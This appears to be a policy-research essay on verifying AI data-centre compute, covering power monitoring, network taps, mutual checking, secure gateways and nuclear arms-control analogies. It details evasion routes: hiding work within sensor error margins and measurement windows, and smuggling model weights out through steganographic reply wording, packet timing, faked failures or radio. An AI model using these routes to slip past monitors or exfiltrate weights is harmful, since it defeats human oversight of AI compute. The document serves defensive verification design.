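A verifier will allow for an error it knows about, and the operator may be able to exploit that allowance. Suppose the verifier uses the data centre's output to judge whether all $N$ chips are busy with declared work, and accepts that confidential mode reduces that output by a fraction $a$. If the true reduction is only $b$, the operator can divert the equivalent of $(a-b)N$ chips and still meet the expected output. With $a = 8\%$, $b = 4\%$ and 10,000 chips, that is 400 chips, or 288,000 chip-hours over 30 days. The operator wouldn't need to tamper with anything, because larger batches or better software could make the true reduction smaller while the allowance stayed the same. The verifier would therefore have to measure the reduction again after each significant update.

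Power readings leave a similar margin. An error of 5% on 10,000 chips at 700 watts each comes to 350 kilowatts, enough to run another 500 chips. If the errors were independent and centred on zero, they would mostly cancel, and the error on the total would be around 0.05%. These are strong assumptions, though. The two cards on which Yang and colleagues tested their improved procedure both read about 5% low, and an operator who had measured every card could assign the hidden job to those that read lowest.

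An error is useful for hiding work when the operator can predict it better than the verifier can. The timing of the A100's 25-millisecond measurement window depends on when the chip started up, and Yang and colleagues say that users can't control it or synchronise with it. Still, their experiment suggests that an operator could find the window by running bursts of work at a steady rhythm and watching whether the reading swings high or low. The operator might then be able to run declared work inside the window and hidden work in the remaining 75 milliseconds. Attestation would detect nothing wrong, because the sensor and its firmware would be exactly as NVIDIA made them.

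### Which external monitors are passive

A separate meter that samples continuously would close that gap. Of the external monitors considered here, only a coil around a power cable leaves the system undisturbed. The operator's current doesn't pass through the coil, as in Kimpson's supply-current experiment, and the computation continues as before. The other monitors, including some that are called passive, do disturb the system, although the disturbance is sometimes too small to matter.

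Libri, Bartolini and Benini (2018), in *DiG*, claimed "no impact / perturbation on the computing resources" for a monitoring system they installed on a 45-node supercomputer. Each node got a separate small computer that sampled the node's power every 20 microseconds with a precision better than 1%, so a heavy load on the node couldn't take processor time away from the sampling. However, the power sensor sits between the power supply and the node's components, so the current has to flow through it. One version of the sensor has a resistance of 100 microohms and would turn about 1 watt into heat at 100 amps, which is trivial for a server that draws around 1,200 watts.

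*DiG* has a weaker claim to independence because, on the supercomputer, it sensed current through a circuit that the node's management processor already relied on and took its performance counters from the node's built-in telemetry.

Measuring from outside the circuit also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues note that clamp meters, which sense the magnetic field around a cable, are considered less accurate than meters in the circuit. A meter on the server's power supply measures everything in the server. To isolate one GPU, Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power that the main processor reported for itself and its memory, and then a baseline for everything else. That baseline was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts in a stress test. The 158-watt difference is about half the GPU's peak draw in their training runs, so the accuracy of the external estimate of the GPU's power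 depended on their baseline and the in-system readings they subtracted.

An optical splitter is "passive" in the engineers' sense that it needs no power supply. But it takes light from the link. If it diverts a share $s$ of the light, the loss in decibels (a logarithmic measure of power) is

$$L = -10\log_{10}(1-s)$$

Diverting 10% of the light weakens the signal by 0.46 decibels, and imperfections and splices can add as much as 0.3 decibels of loss. Cankaya warns that even a 0.5-decibel loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet, because some links already run with little light to spare. Cankaya also warns that brief interruptions can disrupt a training job spread over many chips. Diverting 5% weakens the signal less, but the tap then receives only about 0.05 to 0.1 milliwatts per lane, while the best standard receiver that Cankaya cites for current link speeds needs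 about 0.11. The tap would need a more sensitive detector, and at twice the signalling rate it would probably need amplification.

Cankaya expects splitters to work on the single-mode fibre that typically connects groups of chips. Within a group, operators often use a cheaper type of fibre with less margin for signal loss, where even a 5% splitter works only if technicians also simplify the cabling.

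The electronics behind a splitter can constrain the operator too. A unit of 256 chips may have 128 storage links of 200 gigabits per second each, or 25.6 terabits per second in total. Because average use is low, Cankaya proposes enough tap hardware for about 3 terabits per second. The operator would then have to avoid saturating all the links at once, or the tap would have to skip some of the data. Cankaya considers this a minor scheduling constraint, but the verifier would still have to treat any breach seriously, because the operator could move an undeclared file during a burst that overwhelms the tap.

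A tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal, reconstruct it and send it on. Cankaya suggests adapting retimers, chips that already clean up signals on long cables. In April 2026 he put their delay at about 60 nanoseconds per hop and expected it to be longer on the next generation of links. The delay adds up because chips that share a model exchange results many times per token. If they made 200 exchanges in a row, each through two tapped cables, the total delay would be 24 microseconds, or 0.24% of a 10-millisecond token. Cankaya calls the delay significant, but on these assumptions it looks tolerable for serving customers. A retimer failure would be worse, because it would also take down the link.

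According to Cankaya, the tapswitch would add no delay, but it is in-system. On copper, therefore, the monitor that disturbs the computation less is also less independent.

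## Whether a compromised system can make its own monitor lie

A verifier can measure accidental errors and allow for them, but deliberate interference is harder to allow for because the person behind it knows what the verifier checks and can make false readings look ordinary. A chip that signs a false report is also more dangerous than one that signs nothing, since a missing report at least prompts questions.

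Baker and colleagues and Cankaya both give reasons not to depend on in-system monitors against such an adversary. Put together, their reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. A party that the verifier does not trust controls the hardware or its supply.
2. An in-system monitor's readings depend on that hardware.
3. Nobody can show that the monitor's protections hold against that party.
4. A separate device is easier to secure.

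The conclusion is that the verifier should rely on separate devices. Without the last premise, the argument would show that in-system monitors are risky, but not that any alternative is better.

### Who controls the hardware

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a government that works with every company in its country and has some of the world's most capable hackers. He therefore distrusts any chip, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it in its own country. By that standard, an American verifier could not rely on a chip that NVIDIA, an American company, had made in a Taiwanese factory.

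Commercial audits usually involve a weaker adversary. A company audited by its own country's regulator controls its building and its software, but it probably bought its chips from a vendor with no reason to help it cheat. It can't change the chip's design or sign firmware with the vendor's key, though it has physical access to the chips, so physical attacks remain possible. A company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, is a harder case because it is also the supplier, so even a domestic regulator has to worry about what the designers put in the chips.

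An in-system monitor depends on the system by definition, but this doesn't always let the operator lie. Cankaya describes a memory challenge, in which a device controlled by the verifier requests data from unpredictable places in a server's memory and times the responses. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 or 2 microseconds. The verifier can first fill the memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. If the server then responds correctly and on time, its memory has almost no room left for anything else. Although the responses come from the operator's own machine, rewriting its software would not help the operator fake them.

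This is a narrow exception. Filling the memory of a group of servers would interrupt their work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the verifier included their solid-state drives. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing, measured over a network, can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. A memory challenge also shows only what a memory holds at one moment, so it cannot show what the chips computed earlier.

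### The security record of on-chip features

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. Two concern the industry's habits: the features have a mixed record, and chip companies neglect important security practices. The other four are harder to avoid. Security trades off against performance, the verifier may distrust the supply chain, the operator may control the chip's surroundings, and a flaw in the silicon usually lasts as long as the chip.

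Researchers, some working alone on small budgets, have published ways around hardware security features from Intel, Apple, NVIDIA and other leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the hardware from which a machine's start-up checks begin.) Such flaws matter for workload certificates because these rely on the server's main processor as well as the GPU. But it is unclear from the total how many of the 55 would help an operator deceive a verifier, or how many the companies could fix with an update. The total also depends on how hard people look, so a company that tests more thoroughly may report more flaws.

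The lack of outside testing is probably more telling. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to attack their products. Intel reported discovering 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own staff, and NVIDIA said it had no programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Companies with one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. A flaw that let a state deceive its treaty partners would be worth far more to that state.

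Many of the experts interviewed recommended hardware security modules (HSMs), which do only security work and are therefore simpler to protect. NVIDIA's GPUs instead run security on a processor that also does other work. One expert said it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that they may have to sacrifice performance for security.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips with a figure of $120 billion, which is 4 million chips at $30,000 each, the price of an H100. The 4 million is an estimate of all the data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023. Another estimate they cite puts H100 shipments that year at only half a million, so most of the 4 million were other models. The same source expected 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, which would cost $45–60 billion at $30,000 each. The total grows with every year's sales, but a verifier who needed trustworthy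 chips in only a few data centres would pay much less.

Some devices have become harder to break. Getting around secure boot on an iPhone, known as jailbreaking, was common in the early to mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system was several years out of date. People who jailbreak phones resemble operators of AI chips in an important way, since they usually own the device and can do whatever they like to it. But a state would keep its methods secret, so the public record is weak evidence of what it could do.

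RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about systems designed with security as the first priority. It proposes purpose-built data centres to protect AI models from the most advanced states, and claims that they can be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction), and uses formal methods to prove mathematically that components meet their specifications. The design also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

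This weakens the claim that nobody can secure AI hardware against a state. But RAND's design protects models from thieves and saboteurs, while a verifier has to consider that the data centre's owner may be cheating. An owner who supervised every stage of construction might be justifiably confident in the result but unable to convince a rival.

Even a spotless record would not prove that a chip has no hidden function. Writing in 2004 about the deliberate subversion of computer systems, Anderson, Irvine and Schell saw proving the absence of such a function as the most fundamental part of the security problem. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given security property. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, most practically when the program is small. But a proof about a design is of little use if the factory made something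 else. Cankaya points to research on tampering during manufacture that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem.

If the verifier demands proof, nobody can show that the protections on today's AI chips hold. A state might well demand proof where its own security is at stake, but a domestic regulator could reasonably accept less, such as up-to-date firmware, independent testing and legal penalties for tampering. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing on-chip features may turn out to be secure enough.

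### Separate devices and the operator's secrets

Separate devices avoid the worst of these problems because the verifier can choose the supply chain and technicians can replace a flawed device without touching the AI chip. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the equipment met the 10% target in the 10,000-chip case, replacing all of it would cost at most $30 million.

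The designs can also be public. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security lab that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because these are much easier to study and their makers tend to be more willing to change them.

Still, dedicated security devices have failed too. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their experts said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every HSM it had obtained. Yet other experts recommend HSMs for AI chips. Both may be right if an HSM is merely harder to break than a general-purpose processor. An external monitor would also spend years in the operator's building, so an attacker might have plenty of time with it. Baker and colleagues suggest putting monitors in cases that reveal tampering and routinely inspecting a random sample.

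The operator also has reason to object to a tap, which handles confidential traffic and, if the verifier built it, might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published designs, perhaps developed jointly. The operator would watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart. It would also limit what they can send and how much. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it hard for them to send secrets to the verifier, and for the verifier to send a sabotage command to many of them at once.

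Taking samples apart is a good way to find a few doctored devices among many sound ones. It is less useful if the flaw is in the shared design or the inspectors' instruments can't detect it, because every sample will look fine. The proposal also requires the operator to trust that the device reveals nothing extra, and the verifier to trust that the same device reports accurately.

### Jointly trusted electronics in arms control

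Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. Inspectors who want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before it is dismantled can measure its radiation, but the measurement would also reveal design secrets. Researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that take the measurement, analyse it, and show the inspectors only whether the object passed. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes that this moves the problem into the device's software and electronics. A hidden function there could leak secrets to the inspectors or let a fake warhead pass.

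Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and have failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", and links the quotation to a 2016 paper by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* proposes a warhead check that protects the secret with a physical version of a hash, without electronics or software.

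Kütt and Glaser, who built two information barriers themselves, trace the history of these devices in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) to a system that Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing in the late 1980s. American researchers later built one with five computers to support an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a successor ran Windows XP. The United Kingdom and Norway started their own project in 2007. Most of the designers praised simplicity, but few achieved it. Kütt and Glaser conclude that no device has ever satisfied both the host country, which must be willing to use it on classified objects, and the inspectors, who need high confidence in the result.

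Part of the reason may be that no treaty forced governments to settle the matter. American and Russian agreements focused on missiles and bombers rather than warheads. But Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that this choice reflected the difficulty of inspecting warheads without exposing their design. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the two countries did accept simple electronics for a less sensitive task. Inspectors could use a neutron detector with a commercial counter, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They tested it with a known radiation source but did little to check the counter's software for tampering.

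Two of the newer proposals try to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to understand. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped every one of them. Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw in this processor that would defeat a warhead inspection decades later. The device sorts the radiation it detects into twelve energy bands and compares the number of counts in each band, $M_i$, with the number from a trusted reference object, $T_i$:

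$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A small result means the two objects match. The prototype needed two to three minutes per measurement and recorded spectra essentially as well as a modern system. It needed two new circuit cards to connect the detector, so not all of its hardware was old.

Kowitt and colleagues built a device without digital processing, using about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or take apart individually. A pulsed source sends neutrons through the object, and the circuit counts only those that arrive within time windows agreed in advance. The full signal, which might reveal secrets, appears in only 15 parts. The beam also passes through a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness, so even the permitted counts don't reveal the object's properties. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched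 uranium, which stood in for a real weapon component, from depleted uranium.

They acknowledge several unsolved problems. Someone could swap a part at the factory or during shipping. They do not specify how inspectors would certify the parts, and they do not cover the detector, its power supply or the neutron source.

Neither solution would work for a network tap. The replies from the 10,000 chips come to about 30 gigabits, or 3.75 billion bytes, per second. The processor in the Apple IIe runs at a million clock cycles per second, so it would have to hash 3,750 bytes per cycle. A device with 500 separate parts could not realistically do it either. Modern optical links also need a sophisticated digital chip to turn light into bits. Simplifying the electronics until both sides could inspect them worked for warheads because the calculation was tiny.

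### Mutual checking without a jointly trusted chip

States have long had the option of using their own instruments instead. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) says they have relied where possible on nationally owned ground stations and satellites. But states can't easily use these to see inside sensitive facilities. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, suggests a way to bring each side's electronics into the building and have them check each other.

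The key component is the optical splitter, which both sides can inspect under a microscope because it is only glass, with no transistors or software. In the fuller design from his system overview, a tap would work as follows:

1. A splitter copies the traffic on the monitored link. One copy goes to a hash processor that the verifier trusts, and the operator keeps another.
2. The processor hashes groups of packets. It has fixed circuits and no software, and it does not interpret the contents. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
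3. The hashes leave on a fibre with a second splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them. Any extra or altered bit shows up as a mismatch.
5. The outgoing signal passes through a gateway that the operator controls. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends the data on in batches or at random times. This removes messages hidden in the light itself or in its timing.
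6. Another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's processor, which confirms that the operator did not change the hashes.

The operator can see and recompute everything the verifier's processor sends, so it never has to trust that processor, and the verifier never has to trust the operator's gateway. Both must trust the glass, the one-way optical parts, the cabling and the enclosures, which are much easier to inspect than a chip.

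Ordinary network traffic complicates this because each packet's header contains fields that could carry a hidden message. Cankaya therefore adds a device called an active warden, which overwrites these fields with standard values. But some fields have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack a connection. The operator and the verifier generate the values for these fields together. The operator picks a secret number $a$ and the verifier picks $b$. They exchange the hashes of $a$ and $b$, reveal the numbers, and feed both into an agreed function to get $r=f(a,b)$. Neither side can choose $r$, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The warden uses the values in a fixed order, and each side has a device that checks this, so neither has to trust the warden.

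Hashes alone can't show whether a computation was permitted, so a machine also has to examine a sample of the real data. Cankaya proposes putting three small computer clusters in the operator's building, connected to outside networks only through tightly controlled links. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. All three clusters receive the same data, and their verdict leaves the building only if they agree. Within a cluster, a small trusted device can pass a heavy calculation to a fast AI chip that it doesn't trust. The device withholds the operator's claimed result so that a compromised chip can't simply copy it.

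The protection depends on the clusters not sharing the same flaws. Suppose the operator already controls its own cluster and has a chance $q$ of secretly compromising each of the others independently. Suppose also that there is a chance $c$ of a common flaw that defeats both at once. The chance of getting a false verdict past them is then

$$c+(1-c)q^2$$

With $q=10\%$ and no common flaw, this is 1%. With $c=2\%$, it is almost 3%, mostly because of the common flaw. Cankaya therefore wants the clusters to use different hardware, software and suppliers.

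The scheme reduces the need to trust chips but does not remove it. Each side must still trust its own processors, and Cankaya acknowledges that hardening the supply chain for even one side takes years and expensive infrastructure. A country without advanced chip factories could not meet his standard of domestic manufacture and would have to rely on an ally. The verifier's processor also sits in the operator's building, so it needs the same continuous guarding as the cabling. Cankaya does not expect tamper-proof seals alone to be enough in the near future.

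Mutual checking also can't close one small leak. A dishonest device on the verifier's side could cause an error on purpose, and whether an error occurs conveys one bit of information. At that rate, stealing a model with 27 billion one-byte weights would take 216 billion errors, which the operator would surely notice, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree on a maximum error rate and investigate if it is exceeded, but he doesn't specify the limit.

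Most of the parts already exist, but Cankaya and his collaborators tested the tap only in simulation. He lists several unsolved practical problems, including how to install the devices securely, power them, and raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress. Mutual checking is a credible reply to the objection that an external device needs a chip both sides trust, though nobody has yet shown that it works against a capable attacker. Mutual checking also helps an in-system monitor less, because while an operator can recompute a hash of traffic that both sides received, a verifier outside the chip has no independent copy of most of what happens inside it.

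### More assurance and more exposure

Even if every device works as it should, the verifier may learn more than the operator wants. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, uses the 1963 test-ban negotiations as an example. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. More inspections would have increased certainty but also created more opportunities for espionage. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

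The essay argues that AI makes this trade-off worse, because better analysis lets a verifier infer more from the same data. A verifier might use a series of reports on total chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. It might combine those reports with satellite images, power use and hiring records to work out when the next model is due or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The operator also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from the records the verifier keeps.

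Cankaya's hashes hide the contents of the traffic but probably not its volume. If a tap sends one hash for every fixed number of packets, the number of hashes in a week indicates how busy the data centre was. Sending them in batches would blur the minute-to-minute pattern without changing the weekly total. The operator could add dummy traffic, but the verifier would then have to check that it wasn't hiding something else.

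In-system monitors have the same problem. Compute accounting requires workload certificates that state the chip-hours behind each job, and these would reveal how large the jobs are and when they ran. Exposure therefore depends more on what the verifier receives than on where the monitor is, although a separate device adds the risk of hidden functions.

The essay proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means that the monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the operator should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Mutual checking partly achieves this because the operator sees every bit that leaves, but it can't control what the verifier infers from those bits. According to the essay, it is conjecture whether monitoring of frontier AI chips could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

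## What network taps show and miss

Even a tap that both sides trust captures only the traffic on its own cable, so what the verifier learns depends on where the tap is.

North-south traffic, such as requests, replies, logins and file transfers, has to cross the edge of the building, so taps on the few cables that run outside capture all of it. Cankaya argues that a verifier who could capture and screen this traffic perfectly would need no other taps, because the operator has no other way to send the chips instructions or get results back.

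No single point in a data centre carries all of its east-west traffic. Chips connect within a server or rack, racks connect to form a unit, and units connect to form the data centre. Data goes only as far up this hierarchy as it needs to, so a tap misses traffic that stays below its level. For example, a tap between racks captures traffic from one rack to another, including traffic on its way to other units, but misses traffic between two chips in the same rack, which goes through that rack's own switch.

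Suppose the operator secretly trains a model on 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, spread over four units of 256. In large training runs, each group of chips usually processes its own share of the data, and the groups then combine their gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights). This exchange would pass through any tap between the units. If the operator used only 256 chips, it could keep the exchange inside one unit, where those taps would miss it.

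How much computation a network tap can miss depends on the hardware. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in a single pod, nearly as many as in the entire running case. Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside such a pod without sending data through a tap between pods.

### Tap positions and their cost

The levels also carry different kinds of data. Traffic at the edge is mostly text and files, which an auditor can read. The storage network carries datasets, weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The links between chips carry gradients and intermediate results, which mean little unless the verifier knows which computation they belong to.

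The table gives Cankaya's estimates from April 2026, as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Position of the tap | What it captures | What it misses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building edge (north-south) | Requests, replies, logins, and files entering or leaving | All exchanges among the machines inside | Below 0.01% |
| Storage network (east-west) | Datasets read, weights loaded, checkpoints saved | Undeclared use of a model that is already in the chips' memory | About 0.3–0.75% |
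| Links between units (east-west) | Random samples of the gradients and other results that units exchange | Work that fits inside one unit | About 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a unit (east-west) | Random samples of what racks or servers exchange | Work that fits inside one rack or server | Up to about 1.5% |
| Copper links between chips in a rack (east-west) | Potentially any exchange between chips | Work that fits on one chip | No estimate |

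The estimate for the edge uses Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built with 200,000 GPUs for about $9.3 billion. At full use, it would send about 600 gigabits of replies per second. Cankaya doesn't know how much other traffic crosses the edge of a real AI data centre, so he allows for 100 times as much. Handling that would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) to compute the hashes, and 300 transceivers to convert between light and electrical signals. The total is $885,000. Even at ten times that amount, the taps would cost only about 0.1% as much as the data centre.

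The storage estimate is less certain. Cankaya lists parts totalling $35,000–60,000 for each $12 million unit, or 0.3–0.5% of its cost, but elsewhere he gives 0.6–0.75%. Some data centres would also need about $40,000 of new transceivers per unit.

The 10,000 chips make up about 39 units, worth roughly $470 million. At Cankaya's rates, taps at the edge would cost less than $50,000, sampling between units just under $1 million, and sampling at the most expensive optical level about $7 million. These figures cover only materials, not the guards, cameras and inspections that keep the operator from running a cable around the tap. Those could easily cost more than the taps at the edge.

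### Copper links inside the rack

A rack's copper links carry far more data than any others and are the hardest to tap. Copper is the cheaper way to move data quickly over a few metres, but at current speeds the signal arrives so distorted that a tap needs either a retimer to reconstruct it or access to the switch, where the data is already in digital form. Neither today's switches nor standard retimers pass on a copy of the data, so the vendor would have to change the product. Cankaya expects this change to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

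The amount of data is also a problem. The copper links connecting the 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack can carry 130 terabytes per second in total, about 35,000 times the traffic from all the replies of the 10,000 chips.

These racks also have a lot of memory. An NVL72 has about 13.5 terabytes, so a model with a terabyte of weights fits easily, and the chips can share the work of running it without sending intermediate results outside the rack. A planned successor, the NVL576, would have about 150 terabytes. Cankaya believes that one such rack could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. He offers no calculation, but if he is right, an operator could commit a serious violation inside a single rack, where no optical tap would detect it.

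One response is to treat each rack or unit as a closed box and tap only what enters and leaves it. Cankaya suggests this for data centres that serve models, where a box could contain a few hundred chips. Traffic between chips would stay inside the box, while the requests and replies, which are more informative, would cross a tap. In the running case, the operator declares only serving, so the verifier could insist that the 39 units have no connection to each other except through the tapped links. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would then have to send its gradients through those links, which have far less capacity.

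This doesn't work for a data centre that declares training, because its units have a legitimate reason to exchange gradients. The box would have to be as large as the whole training cluster, or the verifier would need taps on the links between units.

### What random sampling and encryption take away

Units exchange too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya calculates that a single unit could exchange up to 205 terabits per second with the others over 256 fibres. He would put a splitter on every fibre, because the operator could route hidden work through any fibre without one. The splitters would feed an optical switch, which would send the light from one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the tap's processor. The tap would record about 0.01% of the traffic, and the operator couldn't predict which part.

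Sampling works well for detecting long jobs but not brief transfers. Suppose the switch picks one of 256 fibres at random each second and the tap records it for 25 milliseconds, capturing roughly 0.01% of the traffic. A hidden job that keeps four fibres busy for an hour would appear in about 56 recordings. A one-second transfer on one fibre would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of being recorded.

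A recording is useful only if the verifier can tell whether it belongs to declared work. Cankaya wants the operator to label each transfer with its job, its position in the model and the training step. Without labels, the verifier would have to search all the intermediate results from a rerun of the computation for a match.

Hashes are also less useful here than at the edge, because the operator can't store all its east-west traffic and would struggle to regenerate it bit for bit. Cankaya suggests a more practical option, which is for the taps to store the sampled data rather than just hashes. The taps would then hold some of the operator's secrets, so a tap that leaked data could do the operator more harm.

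Encryption is a problem at every level, because a tap can hash encrypted traffic but the verifier can't check the contents later without the key. Cankaya says that traffic at the edge of the building is often readable, because companies usually remove their customers' encryption before the traffic reaches the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume that companies also encrypt traffic between their own sites, so their design puts the tap further inside, where the operator has already decrypted the traffic.

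If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, it can keep the keys and hand them over once they are no longer in use. Confidential computing prevents this because it is designed to keep the keys from whoever runs the servers. If the hardware then discards the keys, nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. Workload certificates therefore conflict with network taps, because the certificates rely on confidential mode, and the more traffic that mode encrypts, the less the verifier can learn from a tap. A program that both sides had approved could release the keys from inside the protected area, but the verifier would then depend on the chip's security to read the recorded traffic.

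As of April 2026, encryption affected a minority of systems. Cankaya reports that Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their AI chips, and that most frontier computing runs on unencrypted internal networks. NVIDIA, however, plans to extend confidential computing across its processors and the links between them.

### A gateway that hashes all traffic at the edge

The most developed design avoids the east-west network altogether. Cankaya and colleagues released it in April 2026 and published a revised version in June. They propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would handle all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. A customer's request would pass through it as follows:

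1. The operator's front-end server decrypts the request and passes it to the gateway.
2. The active warden overwrites the header fields that could carry a hidden message, then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. A processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the contents in case the verifier asks for them.

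The reply takes the same route in reverse. The processor doesn't detect where one reply ends and the next begins. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two replies of 120 and 70 tokens pass through. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to supply both replies and show which parts the hash covers.

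Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work per check. If one hash covered a whole month, checking it would mean repeating a month of computation. Very small groups are risky for the operator, because the verifier could guess their contents. A model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could hash every one and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, which could try $5.2\times10^{20}$ guesses in a month. That is enough to find any sequence of up to

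$$n=\frac{\log(5.2\times10^{20})}{\log(200{,}000)}\approx 3.9$$

tokens. Real text is more predictable than this. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the limit rises to about seven. Covering at least ten tokens with each hash would prevent the attack, and a hash over 100 packets would do so easily.

Storing the replies is affordable. At 3.75 billion bytes per second, replies from the 10,000 chips total about 118 million gigabytes a year. At the design's assumed price of €500 per 28-terabyte hard drive, the operator would need about €2.1 million of drives to store them. Most of the data is repetitive packaging around each token, so compression would reduce the cost considerably.

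The gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving through the tapped cables, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. An operator could still train a forbidden model on 1,000 chips behind the gateway, but would have trouble getting the weights out.

Cankaya and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a verifier who matches enough of the traffic to declared work can become confident that nothing else ran, because the chips would not have had time. That follows only if the declared work kept the chips busy. If customers used 60% of the data centre's capacity overnight, all the traffic could match the operator's records and the equivalent of 4,000 chips would still be free. The verifier would need separate evidence of how much computing the declared work required.

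Blocking outgoing results also does little to prevent hidden work whose results can stay in the building. The operator could keep a forbidden model on its own drives until the agreement ended, unless inspectors wiped the drives first. The gateway doesn't limit incoming instructions either, because customers can write anything in a request and the operator can pose as a customer.

### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

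An operator can try to get results past the gateway by hiding them in permitted traffic. Such a path is called a covert channel. The operator might encode the results in packet headers, the timing or order of packets, apparent equipment failures, or the wording of the model's replies.

The active warden, an idea from the 1980s, deals with most of the first two. Wardens suit the edge of the building because customers won't notice a few milliseconds of delay, but the same delay would slow down chips that are sharing a computation.

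A warden can't remove a message hidden in the wording of a reply without changing the reply. The verifier can repeat the computation to check whether the model would have written those words, but small rounding differences between runs force it to accept some variation, and the operator can hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from tests of one model with 30 billion parameters that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. This assumes that the verifier repeats the computation with the same random choices as the operator. Without such checks, more than 200 times as much information could get through.

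At 15 million tokens per second, 0.1 bits per token comes to 1.5 megabits per second. At that rate, the operator could send a hidden model with 27 billion one-byte weights out of the data centre in 40 hours. This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the operator controls every reply. Even at a tenth of that rate, the transfer would take only about 17 days.

Elsewhere, Cankaya gives a far lower figure of about 100 bits per second for a data centre of 100,000 GPUs with strict controls. At that rate, the same model would take 68 years. The difference probably comes from how exactly the verifier can reproduce the replies, since exact reproduction would leave no variation to hide data in. He describes his numbers as "informed guesses at best" and considers this the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough.

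Some results are small enough to get past the gateway. An operator that secretly tested 16 ways of training a model would need only four bits to report which worked best. Faked hardware failures alone could carry about 60 bits a day out of the 10,000-chip data centre, if Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a larger one scales down in proportion. They concede that blocking every bit is probably futile. The gateway is therefore much better at keeping a stolen or forbidden model inside than at stopping secret research.

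All of this assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. In laboratory tests, researchers have used radio signals from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits per second over three metres, ten times the rate Cankaya estimates could leak through a well-controlled gateway. He expects radio jamming and physical barriers to suppress such signals cheaply. Without these measures, data could leak faster by radio than through a very good gateway.

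### What engineers have built so far

Most of the parts exist. Germany's main stock exchange, for example, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network. This shows that taps can keep complete records of fast traffic for regulators. But the exchange runs the network and chose the devices, so it had no reason to sabotage them. A tap in an AI data centre would have to work in a building that belongs to the party under suspicion.

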